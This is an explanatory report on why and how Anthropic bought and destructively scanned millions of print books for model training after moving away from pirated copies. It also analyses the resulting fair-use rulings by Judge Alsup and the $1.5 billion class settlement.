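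Alsup also found that, as Anthropic trained successive models, it became convinced that books were the most cost-effective route to a world-class model. He cited no exhibit for that sentence, but other exhibits suggest why Anthropic believed this. They include an ablation study, which compares similar models trained with and without some ingredient, in this case book data. Anthropic's researchers tested subsets of both pirated and purchased books, so at least part of the study dates from after the buying began. The authors' lawyers also wrote in a brief that "fiction books improve prose" and that mathematics and science "books improve coding". Anthropic asked the court to hide the second phrase, which suggests that the finding was its own.

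As Anthropic learned how useful books were, it became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated ones "for legal reasons", according to an exhibit Alsup quoted. At some point it stopped using them, and its models got worse. In the class-certification order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup quoted Slack messages about a "performance hit". Anthropic wanted to "recover" by finding books at least as good as the pirated copies, whose quality it called "old-books quality". Alsup didn't date the messages, but he wrote that the drop prompted an effort to identify books to buy.

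Landymore notes that Anthropic denies training any commercial model on the pirated books. The denial is consistent with the Slack messages if the drop appeared in research models. Newsroom Panama reports a denial that covers only LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, which would not rule out a commercial model trained on Books3.

The documents about buying date from 2024. Citing an email among the exhibits, Alsup wrote that Amodei and Anthropic's head of training began by discussing what it would cost to buy "all the books in [L]ib[G]en" and how likely any particular title was to be for sale. Anthropic's buyers then filled a database with details of the books the company wanted but had not yet bought.

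The best-known planning document is also from 2024, and this account of it relies on press reporting. Hershberger (2026), in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book*, quoted its description of Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". She then quoted the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." She also reported Anthropic's estimate that there are about 130 million unique books.

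The publishing journalist Jane Friedman quoted another of the unsealed documents, in which Anthropic wrote that "every book" was worth more to it for training than a smaller number of the most acclaimed literary works. Anthropic did not focus on self-published books, which it considered "lower quality".

In a sworn declaration, Turvey gave the number of tokens Anthropic wanted from the scanning project and the number of books it would need. Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic black out both figures. One exhibit, on "Valuing 1T Tokens", contained rough calculations of what a trillion tokens would be worth. Another was a financial model that valued tokens from different sources. She let Anthropic hide the model's figures because they would have revealed how much each source affected performance.

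### Why Anthropic trained on books

Most of the published statements are about quality. The "performance hit" is the most useful of them because it had already happened, whereas the co-founder's remark of January 2023 was a prediction. It is still weak evidence, because it comes from Slack messages rather than a controlled experiment, and Alsup gave neither the size of the drop nor the tests that revealed it. Dropping the pirated books would also have changed several things at once, since the models would have lost edited prose, facts that appear in few other places, and perhaps a large number of tokens. But Anthropic's staff described the loss as one of "quality" and set out to find books that were as good.

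A desire for fine prose doesn't explain as well why Anthropic preferred buying every book to buying only the most acclaimed ones. Acclaimed books are too few to matter much in a modern training run. Meta announced in April 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. A book of 80,000 words contains about 105,000 tokens, so ten thousand acclaimed books would contain about one billion, or less than 0.01% of that total. Anthropic couldn't have made up the difference by training on them hundreds of times, because repeated text soon stops being useful.

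Different books also seem to teach a model different things. If science books improve coding and novels improve prose, a textbook with clumsy sentences can still be worth buying. Minutes of Anthropic's meetings on acquiring content list subjects as varied as textbooks, religion and consumer non-fiction. The low opinion of self-published books suggests that there was also a minimum standard. Anthropic wanted nearly everything that publishers had chosen to print, and cared less about books like those in BookCorpus.

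Books were valuable to Anthropic but not indispensable. In the fair-use order, Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its models without the plaintiffs' books, or any books at all, by spending more on writers to produce examples of good writing, engineers to turn bad examples into better ones, and energy to run more rounds of training.

Writers could have replaced only a tiny part of the text. One million books of 80,000 words contain 80 billion words. A writer who produced 1,000 usable words a day, 250 days a year, would need 320,000 years to write that much. Alsup was presumably thinking of a much smaller set of examples.

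More computing is a more realistic substitute for books. The authors' expert witness, Ben Zhao, quantified the benefit of books over getting the same result by "brute force" computing. His number would be strong evidence of how cost-effective books were, but Martínez-Olguín kept it secret.

Anthropic told the court that its scanned collection had cost tens of millions of dollars, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025). Amodei estimated that the most expensive models of 2023 cost about $100 million each, so the books were a large purchase even for a leading AI company. But Anthropic could reuse them for every later model. Notes from monthly meetings with its finance staff discuss treating the books as a capital asset, meaning the company would keep them permanently and account for them like equipment.

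### Why it bought books it already had

Better writing is a reason to train on books, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic paid for them. A pirated novel has the same prose as a printed one, and by 2024 Anthropic had been storing millions of pirated books for years. Planning began with the cost of buying all the books in LibGen, and Anthropic already had at least five million of them. Buying those titles would have added almost no new text.

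This counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted books it had no other way to get, and so do its purchases of the plaintiffs' books. Alsup wrote that Anthropic bought copies of all nine titles in the lawsuit, although it already had pirated files of six of them. The sample is very small, and it is skewed because authors whose work was in the pirate collections had the most reason to sue, but it does show that Anthropic didn't limit its purchases to books it lacked.

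Access matters more as a reason when the plan is considered as a whole. If Villalobos and colleagues were right that at most 20% of published books existed in digital form, and there are 130 million books, then at least 104 million exist only on paper. Collecting "all the books in the world" would therefore require scanning. Access may also have been part of the appeal of textbooks, which publishers rarely put online for free. But no one in the published quotations gives offline or paywalled text as the reason for the project. The first few million purchases also did not have to include many paper-only titles, since Villalobos and colleagues thought that at least ten million books were already digital.

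Legal risk explains the LibGen email better. Anthropic had grown uneasy about training on pirated books and stopped, and its models had then got worse. The cost of buying LibGen's books was roughly the cost of getting the same text back lawfully. On this reading, Anthropic first bought books to replace a collection it had but no longer wanted to use.

The email could also have a more mundane explanation. Anthropic already had a copy of LibGen's catalogue, which listed millions of titles with their ISBNs, and might have used it to estimate the price of a very large library, whatever the library was for. Replacement is the likelier purpose, though, because Alsup wrote that the "performance hit" led directly to the search for books to buy.

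Fear of a lawsuit cannot by itself explain why Anthropic paid for books. The cheapest way to avoid the legal problem would have been to stop using copyrighted books altogether. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars instead, so it must have wanted the text for some other reason and thought it was worth the money. It also kept the pirated files after deciding not to train on them, which a company worried mainly about a lawsuit would be unlikely to do.

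Anthropic may have kept Project Panama secret to avoid bad publicity, which makes the secrecy weaker evidence of legal fear. Landymore takes it as a sign that Anthropic knew how bad destroying books would look. The exhibits include an email about public-relations risk, but the judge's order does not give its contents.

### Whether Anthropic feared running out

Judges and journalists have quoted no passage from Anthropic's documents that gives a shortage of text as a reason for buying books. Martínez-Olguín described dozens of exhibits in her order without mentioning a shortage. For now, the idea that a shortage motivated the purchases is an inference from the industry's forecasts and the timing of Turvey's hiring.

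The public record can't rule the motive out. Anthropic was allowed to hide many of its figures, and the thousands of unsealed pages may contain a remark about scarcity that nobody has quoted. Of the exhibits she described, the calculations on "Valuing 1T Tokens" come closest to suggesting that motive. They include an estimate of "tokens in our corpus by then", so somebody at Anthropic was forecasting how much text the company would later have, though that could have been simply to plan its budget.

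The lawsuit also affected which documents became public. The authors' lawyers were looking for evidence that Anthropic valued the creative expression in books, so statements about good writing were bound to turn up. But they also hired an expert to estimate what Anthropic would have been willing to pay for books, and a memo about a shortage would have helped that argument, because scarce goods fetch higher prices. The absence of such a memo from the public documents is therefore weak evidence against the scarcity explanation.

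Calculating how much text the books contain gives stronger evidence. The table compares three quantities of books with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, assuming 105,000 tokens for an ordinary book and 160,000 for a book of average length in Books3.

| Books | Tokens at 105,000 per book | Share of 15 trillion | Tokens at 160,000 per book | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 trillion | 0.7% | 0.16 trillion | 1.1% |
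| 5 million | 0.5 trillion | 3.5% | 0.8 trillion | 5.3% |
| 130 million | 14 trillion | 91% | 21 trillion | 139% |

Anthropic has not published the size of its own training runs, but Alsup referred to "trillions of word fragments" and Martínez-Olguín to trillions of words, so the comparison is probably fair.

One million books would have added less than 1% to the text for a run of that size, or about 1% if the books were long. Five million would have added a few per cent. Spending tens of millions of dollars on so little extra text makes more sense if Anthropic thought a token from a book was worth much more than an average token from the web. If it had mainly feared running out of tokens, it could have collected web pages for far less money.

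At the lower figure, all 130 million books contain almost as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, so they would nearly double a single developer's supply. But training datasets were growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the added text would have covered only roughly eight months of growth. Anthropic bought millions of books. If the number was in the low millions, that is only a few per cent of the total.

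Alsup wrote that both sides agreed Anthropic needed billions of words to train a model, and that it would have needed millions of books per model if it had used nothing else. By the same arithmetic, about three million books would have been enough for a run the size of GPT-3's, at 300 billion tokens. A run of 15 trillion tokens would take 143 million books, which is more than Anthropic thought existed.

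Anthropic also did not train on everything it bought. According to the fair-use order, it put two different subsets of the scanned books into the data mixes for two models, and each subset was only a fraction of the collection. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, bad scans or books that arrived too late. Still, a developer desperate for tokens would have had a strong reason to use every readable page.

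According to the press report *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026), planning documents indicate that Anthropic also hoped to address model collapse, the degradation that occurs when models train on text contaminated by the output of other models. Printed books would help, since most of them are older than chatbots. This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor. Saueurs quotes no document on the point, and Alsup did not mention it in either order. The report also dates the unsealing to late July, although Hershberger had quoted the same planning document in January.

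The record fits a shortage of suitable books better than a general shortage. After Anthropic stopped training on pirated copies, it was short of well-edited books that it felt able to use, and buying a few million could do much to fix that. To give books the same 4.5% share and 2.23 passes as in LLaMA's training mix, a developer planning a 15-trillion-token run would need about 300 billion tokens of books, or 2.9 million books of ordinary length.

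## Why Anthropic chose print, and how it bought and scanned the books, 2024 to 2025

In February 2024, Anthropic gave Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, the job of acquiring books on this scale. According to the fair-use order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic wanted him to find every book in the world while avoiding as much of what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog" as he could. That goal weighed against any method that required negotiating for books one at a time.

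Turvey could license books from publishers, buy e-books, borrow from libraries or buy printed copies. Only a licence clearly permitted training a model on the text.

### Asking publishers

Alsup wrote that Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers in spring 2024 to ask about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going. In its motion for summary judgment, Anthropic (2025) told the court instead that it had explored licensing through publishers broadly and found it unworkable. It said that some publishers did not hold the necessary rights, and that the few that did offered small amounts of text on terms it thought it couldn't justify. It also said that Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Penguin Random House, which publish the plaintiffs, offered nothing.

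Both accounts call for some caution. Alsup had to draw inferences in the authors' favour, and Anthropic wanted to show that no market for training licences could exist, because that would help its fair-use defence. In his sworn declaration, Turvey discusses volumes and prices for books that Anthropic might buy or license, so some of the talks may have gone further than an email. Still, Turvey doesn't seem to have pressed the publishers very hard, even though he was looking for every book in the world.

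By November 2024, a major publisher's price for AI training rights was public. HarperCollins, the first of the five largest US trade publishers to make such a deal, agreed to let a technology company train models on selected nonfiction from its backlist (books published in earlier years). Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) gives the terms. The buyer would pay $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between HarperCollins and the author. A book was included only if its author opted in. The buyer promised to limit how much of a book its models could reproduce word for word, and not to train on pirated text. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft.

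The opt-in rule supports Anthropic's point about rights. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, took it as an acknowledgement that the right to license a book for AI belongs to the author. If she is right, a deal with a publisher also requires each writer's consent. This deal involved more than 150 authors in Australia alone, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024). Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy with the terms, in large part because they didn't know the buyer's name. He also wondered what would happen after three years, since nobody can untrain a model.

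Other publishers' statements are also consistent with Anthropic's account. Simon & Schuster told the magazine that it was not in talks to license its books for AI training, and Hachette said it had not licensed any of its books. Academic publishers were more willing to make deals, and Taylor & Francis and Wiley had both announced AI agreements that year.

Anthropic's lawyers also calculated that licensing one million books would take more than 2.7 years at 1,000 licences a day, seven days a week. On HarperCollins's terms, the first licences would have about three months left to run when Anthropic signed the last one. At the lawyers' figure of 100,000 tokens per book, the million books would yield 100 billion tokens, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The calculation somewhat overstates the time needed, since one contract with a large publisher can cover thousands of titles, but it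 is a reasonable estimate for a case where every author had to agree separately.

### E-books, loans and paper

E-books would have been the easiest format to use, because their text is already digital and usually comes from the publisher's own files. But retailers generally license e-books to customers instead of selling them copies, and the licence usually forbids extracting or copying the text. Many e-books are also encrypted, and US law generally forbids customers to break the encryption, even on books they have paid for. To get a million e-books without breaching such terms, Anthropic would have had to go back to the publishers and negotiate. It might also have had to pay more, since Alsup accepted that authors could have charged more for digital copies than for print.

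Google borrowed the books it scanned. Anthropic described that project as scanning millions of books from a dozen or so university libraries, and in a later brief Anthropic (2025) cited two court decisions that had found it to be fair use. Borrowing gives access to books that no dealer has in stock, but libraries want their books back intact, so the borrower has to scan them with their bindings on. Each library also has to agree, which requires negotiation and makes it very hard to keep the project secret.

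Tech Brew (2026) reports that Anthropic considered approaching libraries, including "chronically underfunded" ones, to buy books. It also considered approaching the Strand, a large New York bookshop that sells used books. If Anthropic had bought a library's surplus books, it would not have had to return them.

Printed books were technically the worst choice, because Anthropic would have to turn every page back into digital text, but they were the only choice that didn't involve asking anyone for permission. A customer can buy a printed book without signing a contract, and under the first-sale doctrine in US copyright law, the owner of a lawfully made copy may resell or dispose of it freely. Whether the owner could also scan the book to train a model was still an open question in 2024, and Anthropic went ahead before a court had ruled on it.

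Used copies were also cheaper, since dealers who take in unwanted books by the truckload can sell them for a few dollars each. Anthropic's copies were "mostly" used, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Authors and publishers earn nothing from used sales, so they gained little when Anthropic started paying for books.

### Buying each book once

Anthropic's buyers worked from their database of wanted titles. They meant to buy each book only once, according to the class-certification order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, since a second copy would waste money and could put duplicates back into the training text.

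Anthropic mainly used ISBNs to identify books quickly and to learn about their editions and languages. Publishers have used these numbers since 1970, and parts of each number identify the language or region, the publisher and the title. For books on Amazon, Anthropic sometimes used Amazon's own product numbers, which also cover self-published titles.

ISBNs can't catch every duplicate, because the hardback and paperback editions of a novel have different numbers even when the text is the same. Most books from before 1970 have no ISBN unless a publisher has reissued them. In these cases a buyer has to compare titles and authors, and watch for variant spellings and changed subtitles. It isn't clear how well Anthropic avoided buying duplicates. Alsup wrote only that the scanned collection held "one or more copies" of each of the plaintiffs' nine books.

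Once it had the list, Turvey's team emailed major distributors and retailers about bulk purchases for Anthropic's "research library". Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting, names two used-book dealers, Better World Books and World of Books, and says Anthropic often bought in batches of tens of thousands. An exhibit listed in Martínez-Olguín's sealing order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California supports the first name. It is an inventory of consumer books "remaining" and "currently available" from "BWB", presumably Better World Books. The word "remaining" suggests that Anthropic had already bought part of the dealer's stock and was working through the rest. Another exhibit is an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, so the search went beyond books in English.

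A used-book dealer's stock consists of what people have given away or sold, so it contains many copies of old bestsellers and few of most academic monographs. A buyer who wants one copy of every book will find less to buy in each new batch and will need more dealers. This may be why Anthropic also contacted distributors, who supply new books.

Buying print books suited a company that wanted to keep its project quiet. A training licence requires the consent of many authors, who are likely to ask who the buyer is, as Gottlieb's clients did. A dealer with a warehouse to clear has less reason to ask. Secrecy may also have helped keep prices down, since a dealer who knew a customer wanted one copy of everything could charge more for scarcer titles. But warehouses, contractors and recyclers all had to know something about the project, and it became public through Anthropic's own documents when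 authors sued.

### Cutting and scanning

Anthropic hired contractors to do the scanning. The exhibits include a "Datamation Book Scanning Proposal", in which Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic redact the prices and almost everything else except the quantities. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions of books* quotes what is probably the same document. Anthropic wanted an experienced contractor to convert 500,000 to two million books in six months, or about 4,000 to 15,000 books a day, five days a week.

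A "hydraulic powered cutting machine" would first "neatly cut" the books, according to the document quoted in Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026). Staff would then feed the pages through high-speed production scanners. Le360's article on Project Panama explains that the contractors removed the bindings so that single pages could pass through the scanners. According to Alsup, they also scanned the front and back covers of paperbacks.

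Removing a book's binding saves a lot of scanning time. A scanner that feeds 100 sheets a minute and photographs both sides at once finishes a 300-page book, which has 150 sheets, in a minute and a half. If the book is still bound, a person or a robot has to turn each leaf, flatten the pages and photograph them. At six seconds for each pair of facing pages, the same book takes 15 minutes.

Scanning two million books would take 50,000 hours as loose sheets and 500,000 hours with the bindings on. A contractor working 16 hours a day, five days a week, has about 2,080 hours in six months. To finish in that time, it would need about 24 sheet-fed scanners for loose sheets or 240 stations for bound books, most of them staffed. These estimates assume round scanning speeds, and paper jams, brittle pages and the time spent cutting would reduce the difference somewhat. Even so, a six-month deadline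 would be hard to meet with the bindings on, and most of the extra cost would be wages.

Loose pages also give better images. In a bound book, the paper curves into the spine, so the lines of text look bent and dark near the inner margin. A loose page lies flat, so its lines are straight and evenly lit, which helps software recognize the text.

Slashdot reports that the discarded paper went to recyclers. By then the pages had little resale value, and storing millions of unbound books would have cost money. Dataconomy's *Anthropic trashed millions of books to train its AI* (2025) found no indication in the court documents that Anthropic had destroyed rare books, since it bought in bulk from major retailers. That makes the loss of a valuable first edition unlikely, but Anthropic could more easily have destroyed scarce books that were cheap and that few libraries kept.

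### From page images to text

A scanner produces only pictures of pages, so optical character recognition (OCR) software then has to identify each letter. Each book became a PDF with both the page images and machine-readable text. Keeping the images was sensible because Anthropic planned to store its books forever and could later run better OCR software on the images without needing the paper.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes over a whole book. Suppose the software gets 99% of characters right, its mistakes are random, and the average word has five letters. About 5% of words will then contain a mistake, or roughly 4,000 in a book of 80,000 words. At 99.9% accuracy, the total falls to about 400. Anthropic has not published an error rate for its scans.

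In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text that comes next, including any mistakes. Text-recognition software can confuse "rn" with "m", which turns "modern" into "modem". Training on the phrase "the modem novel" makes the model slightly more likely to predict "modem" in that position. One such error does little harm, because the correct phrase appears far more often elsewhere. Errors that recur in the same form are worse, because they give the model a consistent pattern to learn. Examples are a running header that lands in the middle of a sentence on every page, or a word split in two by a line break. Damaged words also tend to break into more tokens than correct ones, so training on them takes more computing power.

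Recognition errors do the most damage in equations, tables and computer code, where one wrong symbol can change the meaning and the surrounding words give little help in correcting it. Mathematics and science books are therefore the most likely to be garbled, and the authors had argued in their brief that these books improve a model's coding.

Scanned text was therefore worse than the pirated collections in one respect. Much of LibGen consisted of e-books, whose text had come from publishers' files without any scanning. To match the "old-books quality", Anthropic had to scan paper books for text it already had in cleaner form.

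Recognition errors also make duplicates harder to find. Alsup described a common method called hashing, in which software turns a passage into a short code. Identical passages get identical codes, but changing a single letter normally changes the code. To compare two books, software can divide each into passages and count the matching codes. For an e-book and a scan of the same novel, divided into 50-word passages, about 78% of the codes would match if 99.9% of the scanned characters were correct, but only 8% would match at 99%. Engineers can allow for this by accepting looser matches, at the risk of discarding books that merely quote each other at length.

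### From the library into a data mix

The finished PDFs went into what Alsup called the central library, the permanent store that also held Anthropic's pirated books. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the printed books as it acquired them, and later worked on better search tools and fuller entries because researchers sometimes wanted to find a particular book.

Before training on scanned books from its library, Anthropic selected and cleaned them the same way it did the pirated books. During cleaning, engineers could also remove duplicates, or drop a whole category of books if it looked unhelpful alongside the rest of the training text.

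Software then divided the cleaned text into tokens and replaced each token with a number from a dictionary Anthropic had made. A 77,000-word book became a sequence of about 100,000 numbers, which the training software copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic told the court that even estimating how many copies it had made of each book would be impractical.

Alsup also wrote that Anthropic reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". That would be strange, because a model trained on the text has to write grammatical English. He may have been describing how a tokenizer splits "studying" into "study" and "ing", which preserves the whole word.

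Anthropic trained each of the two models Alsup described on only a fraction of the scanned books. He also cited Zhao, the authors' expert, who counted at least three subsets of the scans that Anthropic had used for training. The authors' brief compared the number of books Anthropic bought with the number it used. Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic hide only the first digit of each figure, because she thought the public needed to see the proportion between them.

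### What a million tokens cost

The exact prices are still secret, but the rounded totals allow an estimate. Anthropic bought millions of books and spent tens of millions of dollars, a sum that Tech Brew also reports. The calculation is

cost per million tokens = cost per book × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens per book

The table uses 100,000 tokens per book, the figure from Anthropic's licensing calculation. The three purchase rows are assumptions that cover most of the range the totals allow, and the spending is assumed to include both the books and the scanning.

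| | Total cost | Books | Cost per book | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, low estimate | $20 million | 5 million | $4 | $40 |
| Purchase, middle estimate | $30 million | 3 million | $10 | $100 |
| Purchase, high estimate | $90 million | 2 million | $45 | $450 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

Text from a HarperCollins licence cost 500 times as much as text from a scanned book on the middle estimate, and more than 100 times as much on the high estimate. One million licences at $5,000 each would have cost $5 billion, while Alsup put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion.

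HarperCollins's $5,000 fee bought permission to train on a book, whereas Anthropic bought only the paper copy and took the risk that a court would forbid it to train on the scans. The fee was also for selected books in a new market, and a buyer of millions would presumably have paid less per title. Meta staff had discussed paying $10 a book for full rights in 2023, which would have made a licence as cheap as a scan. But many authors hesitated at $2,500, so few would have accepted a share of $10.

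Scanned books were cheaper than licences but still expensive compared with computing. If a training run on 15 trillion tokens cost $100 million, the figure Amodei gave for the most expensive models of 2023, computing cost about $7 per million tokens. At $100 per million tokens, acquiring each token from a book would have cost Anthropic about 15 times as much as training on it once. If a model used only a quarter of the collection, the acquisition cost would rise to $400 per million tokens used. But later models could use the same files at no further charge, whereas HarperCollins's licence ran for three years.

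## How the court judged the purchased and the pirated books, 2025 to 2026

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued his fair-use order on 23 June 2025, after Anthropic had already bought and scanned books. He held that Anthropic could train on the authors' books and scan the copies it had bought, but had no right to build a library from pirated copies.

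Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor is more likely to favour the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.

Anthropic wanted Alsup to treat everything it had done with the books as a single use, training. The authors replied that Anthropic had also built a permanent library, which needed its own justification. Alsup agreed with the authors and weighed the fair-use factors three times.

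| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Scanning the purchased books

Alsup started from the fact that Anthropic had paid for its printed books. The first-sale doctrine let it keep or discard them but gave it no right to copy them. A scan is a copy, so Anthropic still had to show that the scanning was fair use.

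The ruling on the purchased books depended largely on the number of copies. Each digital file replaced one printed book, which the contractors destroyed, so Anthropic kept only one copy of each book it had paid for. Earlier courts had been more generous, allowing Google to scan library books for its search tool and viewers to record television programmes at home, although both practices left at least one extra copy. Alsup contrasted these cases with Napster, the file-sharing service, whose users made millions of extra copies for one another.

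Alsup then considered why Anthropic wanted files instead of paper books. Files take up less space, and staff can search them. Neither advantage involves what the author created, so he saw no harm from the scanning to the author's interests. He also found no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the files outside the company.

Destroying the paper books therefore helped Anthropic's defence a good deal. If Anthropic had kept them, it would have had two copies of each book after paying for one. It could then have resold the paper copy and kept the text, and the next company could have bought the same paperback and done the same, so one sale might have supplied the whole industry. Alsup returned to this point when he considered the amount copied, and wrote that there was "no surplus copying".

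Nothing in the order suggests that Anthropic destroyed the books for this reason. Loose pages are faster to scan, which is enough to explain the cutting. Fair use doesn't generally require destroying the originals. Google returned its books to the libraries and still won, on the different ground that its tool revealed information about books and showed only short extracts.

The authors objected that they could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies. Alsup assumed this was true, and even that the scanning had cost them sales, but held that copyright does not entitle anyone to charge different prices for the same book in different formats. The authors also warned that digital files could leak more easily than paper. Alsup saw no sign that Anthropic meant to distribute the files or could not protect them, and said the authors could sue over any further copies.

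Anthropic had asked for a broader ruling, arguing that the scanning was fair because training reasonably required it. That argument would also have excused the pirated library, since those files were a step towards training too. Alsup's narrower ground could apply only to the purchased books, because Anthropic had paid for each copy, replaced it with a scan and kept the scan to itself. This gave companies a strong reason to buy a used paperback rather than download the same novel for free.

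The ruling did not fully protect Anthropic even for the purchased library. Hundreds of engineers could open the files, and some made copies for purposes other than training. Alsup declined to rule on those copies because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

### Keeping the pirated books

Alsup doubted that anybody could justify downloading a book from a pirate site if it was for sale, even to use it once for training and then delete it. He did not have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept every file, including those it had decided never to train on. He quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had conceded at the hearing that "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want.

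Anthropic also argued that it could have avoided paying the authors by borrowing the books from a library or buying them second-hand. Alsup answered that it had done neither. He responded to the argument that one lost sale was too small to matter by saying that a court has to ask what would happen if it allowed everyone to do the same.

Buying a book that it had already downloaded from LibGen gave Anthropic a lawful copy for future training, but Anthropic remained liable for the pirated one. Alsup said that the later purchase might affect the damages. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

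### Why training could use so many books

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative", because a model uses books to learn statistical relationships between pieces of text and then generates new text. He assumed the authors were right that Anthropic's models had memorised their books. This did not help them, because they had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. If Claude did start giving users infringing copies, he wrote, the authors could bring a different case.

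The authors compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and said they should be able to refuse permission for the training. Alsup thought the comparison worked against them, because people may have to pay to get a book but don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

The plaintiffs also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defence. Ross, a legal-research start-up, had trained its software on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. Alsup considered the case different because Ross had built a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its software found existing court opinions rather than writing anything new.

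Alsup took more seriously the objection that Anthropic didn't need these books, since copying is harder to defend when the copier could have done without it. But he held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. He concluded that Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of books per model even if books were only a small fraction of the training data.

That figure is easy to reproduce for an older model such as GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. If books made up 10% of those tokens, training would need 30 billion tokens of books, or about 290,000 books at 105,000 tokens each. Alsup reasoned that because Anthropic needed so many books, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next". Uncomfortably, this reasoning makes copying a particular book easier to defend when the company copies many others as well.

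### The dispute over market harm

The authors predicted that models trained on their books would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed that they were right, but said their complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the authors had no legal right to the income from it.

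Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, disagreed with Alsup about competition two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce an enormous number of competing works with little time or effort. He called this effect market dilution, and thought it could count as harm even if no output resembled any particular book, and that it would often defeat a fair-use defence. Meta won anyway because the authors had presented almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria agreed with Alsup about lost licence fees.

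Paying for books would not protect a company from Chhabria's objection, because a novel that Claude writes competes with human novels whether Anthropic trained Claude on a pirated file or a second-hand paperback. Chhabria was also more lenient than Alsup about the source of the books. He judged Meta's downloads in light of the training they served, much as Anthropic had wanted Alsup to do. If other judges follow Chhabria, the purchases will protect Anthropic less than Alsup's order suggests. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both judges ruled only on the facts before them, and later cases will depend on their own facts.

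### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before the trial on the pirated books. Judge Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works.

Anthropic had seven million pirated files, but the list contains only about 7% as many works, because many files were duplicates and a book had to meet several conditions. It had to be in the company's copy of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, so a book found only in Books3 did not qualify. It also needed an ISBN or an Amazon number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in time.

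The payment per work is four times $750, the usual statutory minimum. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work. For the whole list, the minimum comes to about $360 million and the maximum to about $72 billion. A jury was unlikely to award anything near the maximum, but even a small part of it could have ruined Anthropic, whose annual revenue was somewhere over $1 billion when Alsup ruled.

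Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) includes an estimate of $3,127 per claimed work after legal fees and other costs. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher usually split the money equally. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees, and one class member appealed over the terms, including the exclusion of unregistered books.

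According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts this instalment at about $2,203 per book and reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November made the company's final payment due within 30 days.

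The settlement does not cover the scanned books because the authors had already lost that part of the case. They had proposed a second group of claimants for books that Anthropic bought, scanned and used in training, but Alsup ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use. Only the claims over pirated copies were left for trial, so Anthropic had a reason to pay only for those. One objector asked Martínez-Olguín to end the use of scanned books for training, and she replied that the request went beyond the settlement.

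Owners of listed works gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, which probably includes any scans of the same titles. They kept their claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. Owners of books that Anthropic bought but never pirated receive no money and keep all their claims.

Press reports had differed on what Anthropic denied. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic states only that it did not train any commercially released model on its LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files.

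Each listed book cost Anthropic about $3,000, roughly 300 times as much as buying and scanning a book if that cost $10. The payment did not include a licence for future training. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its scans.

### What force the order has

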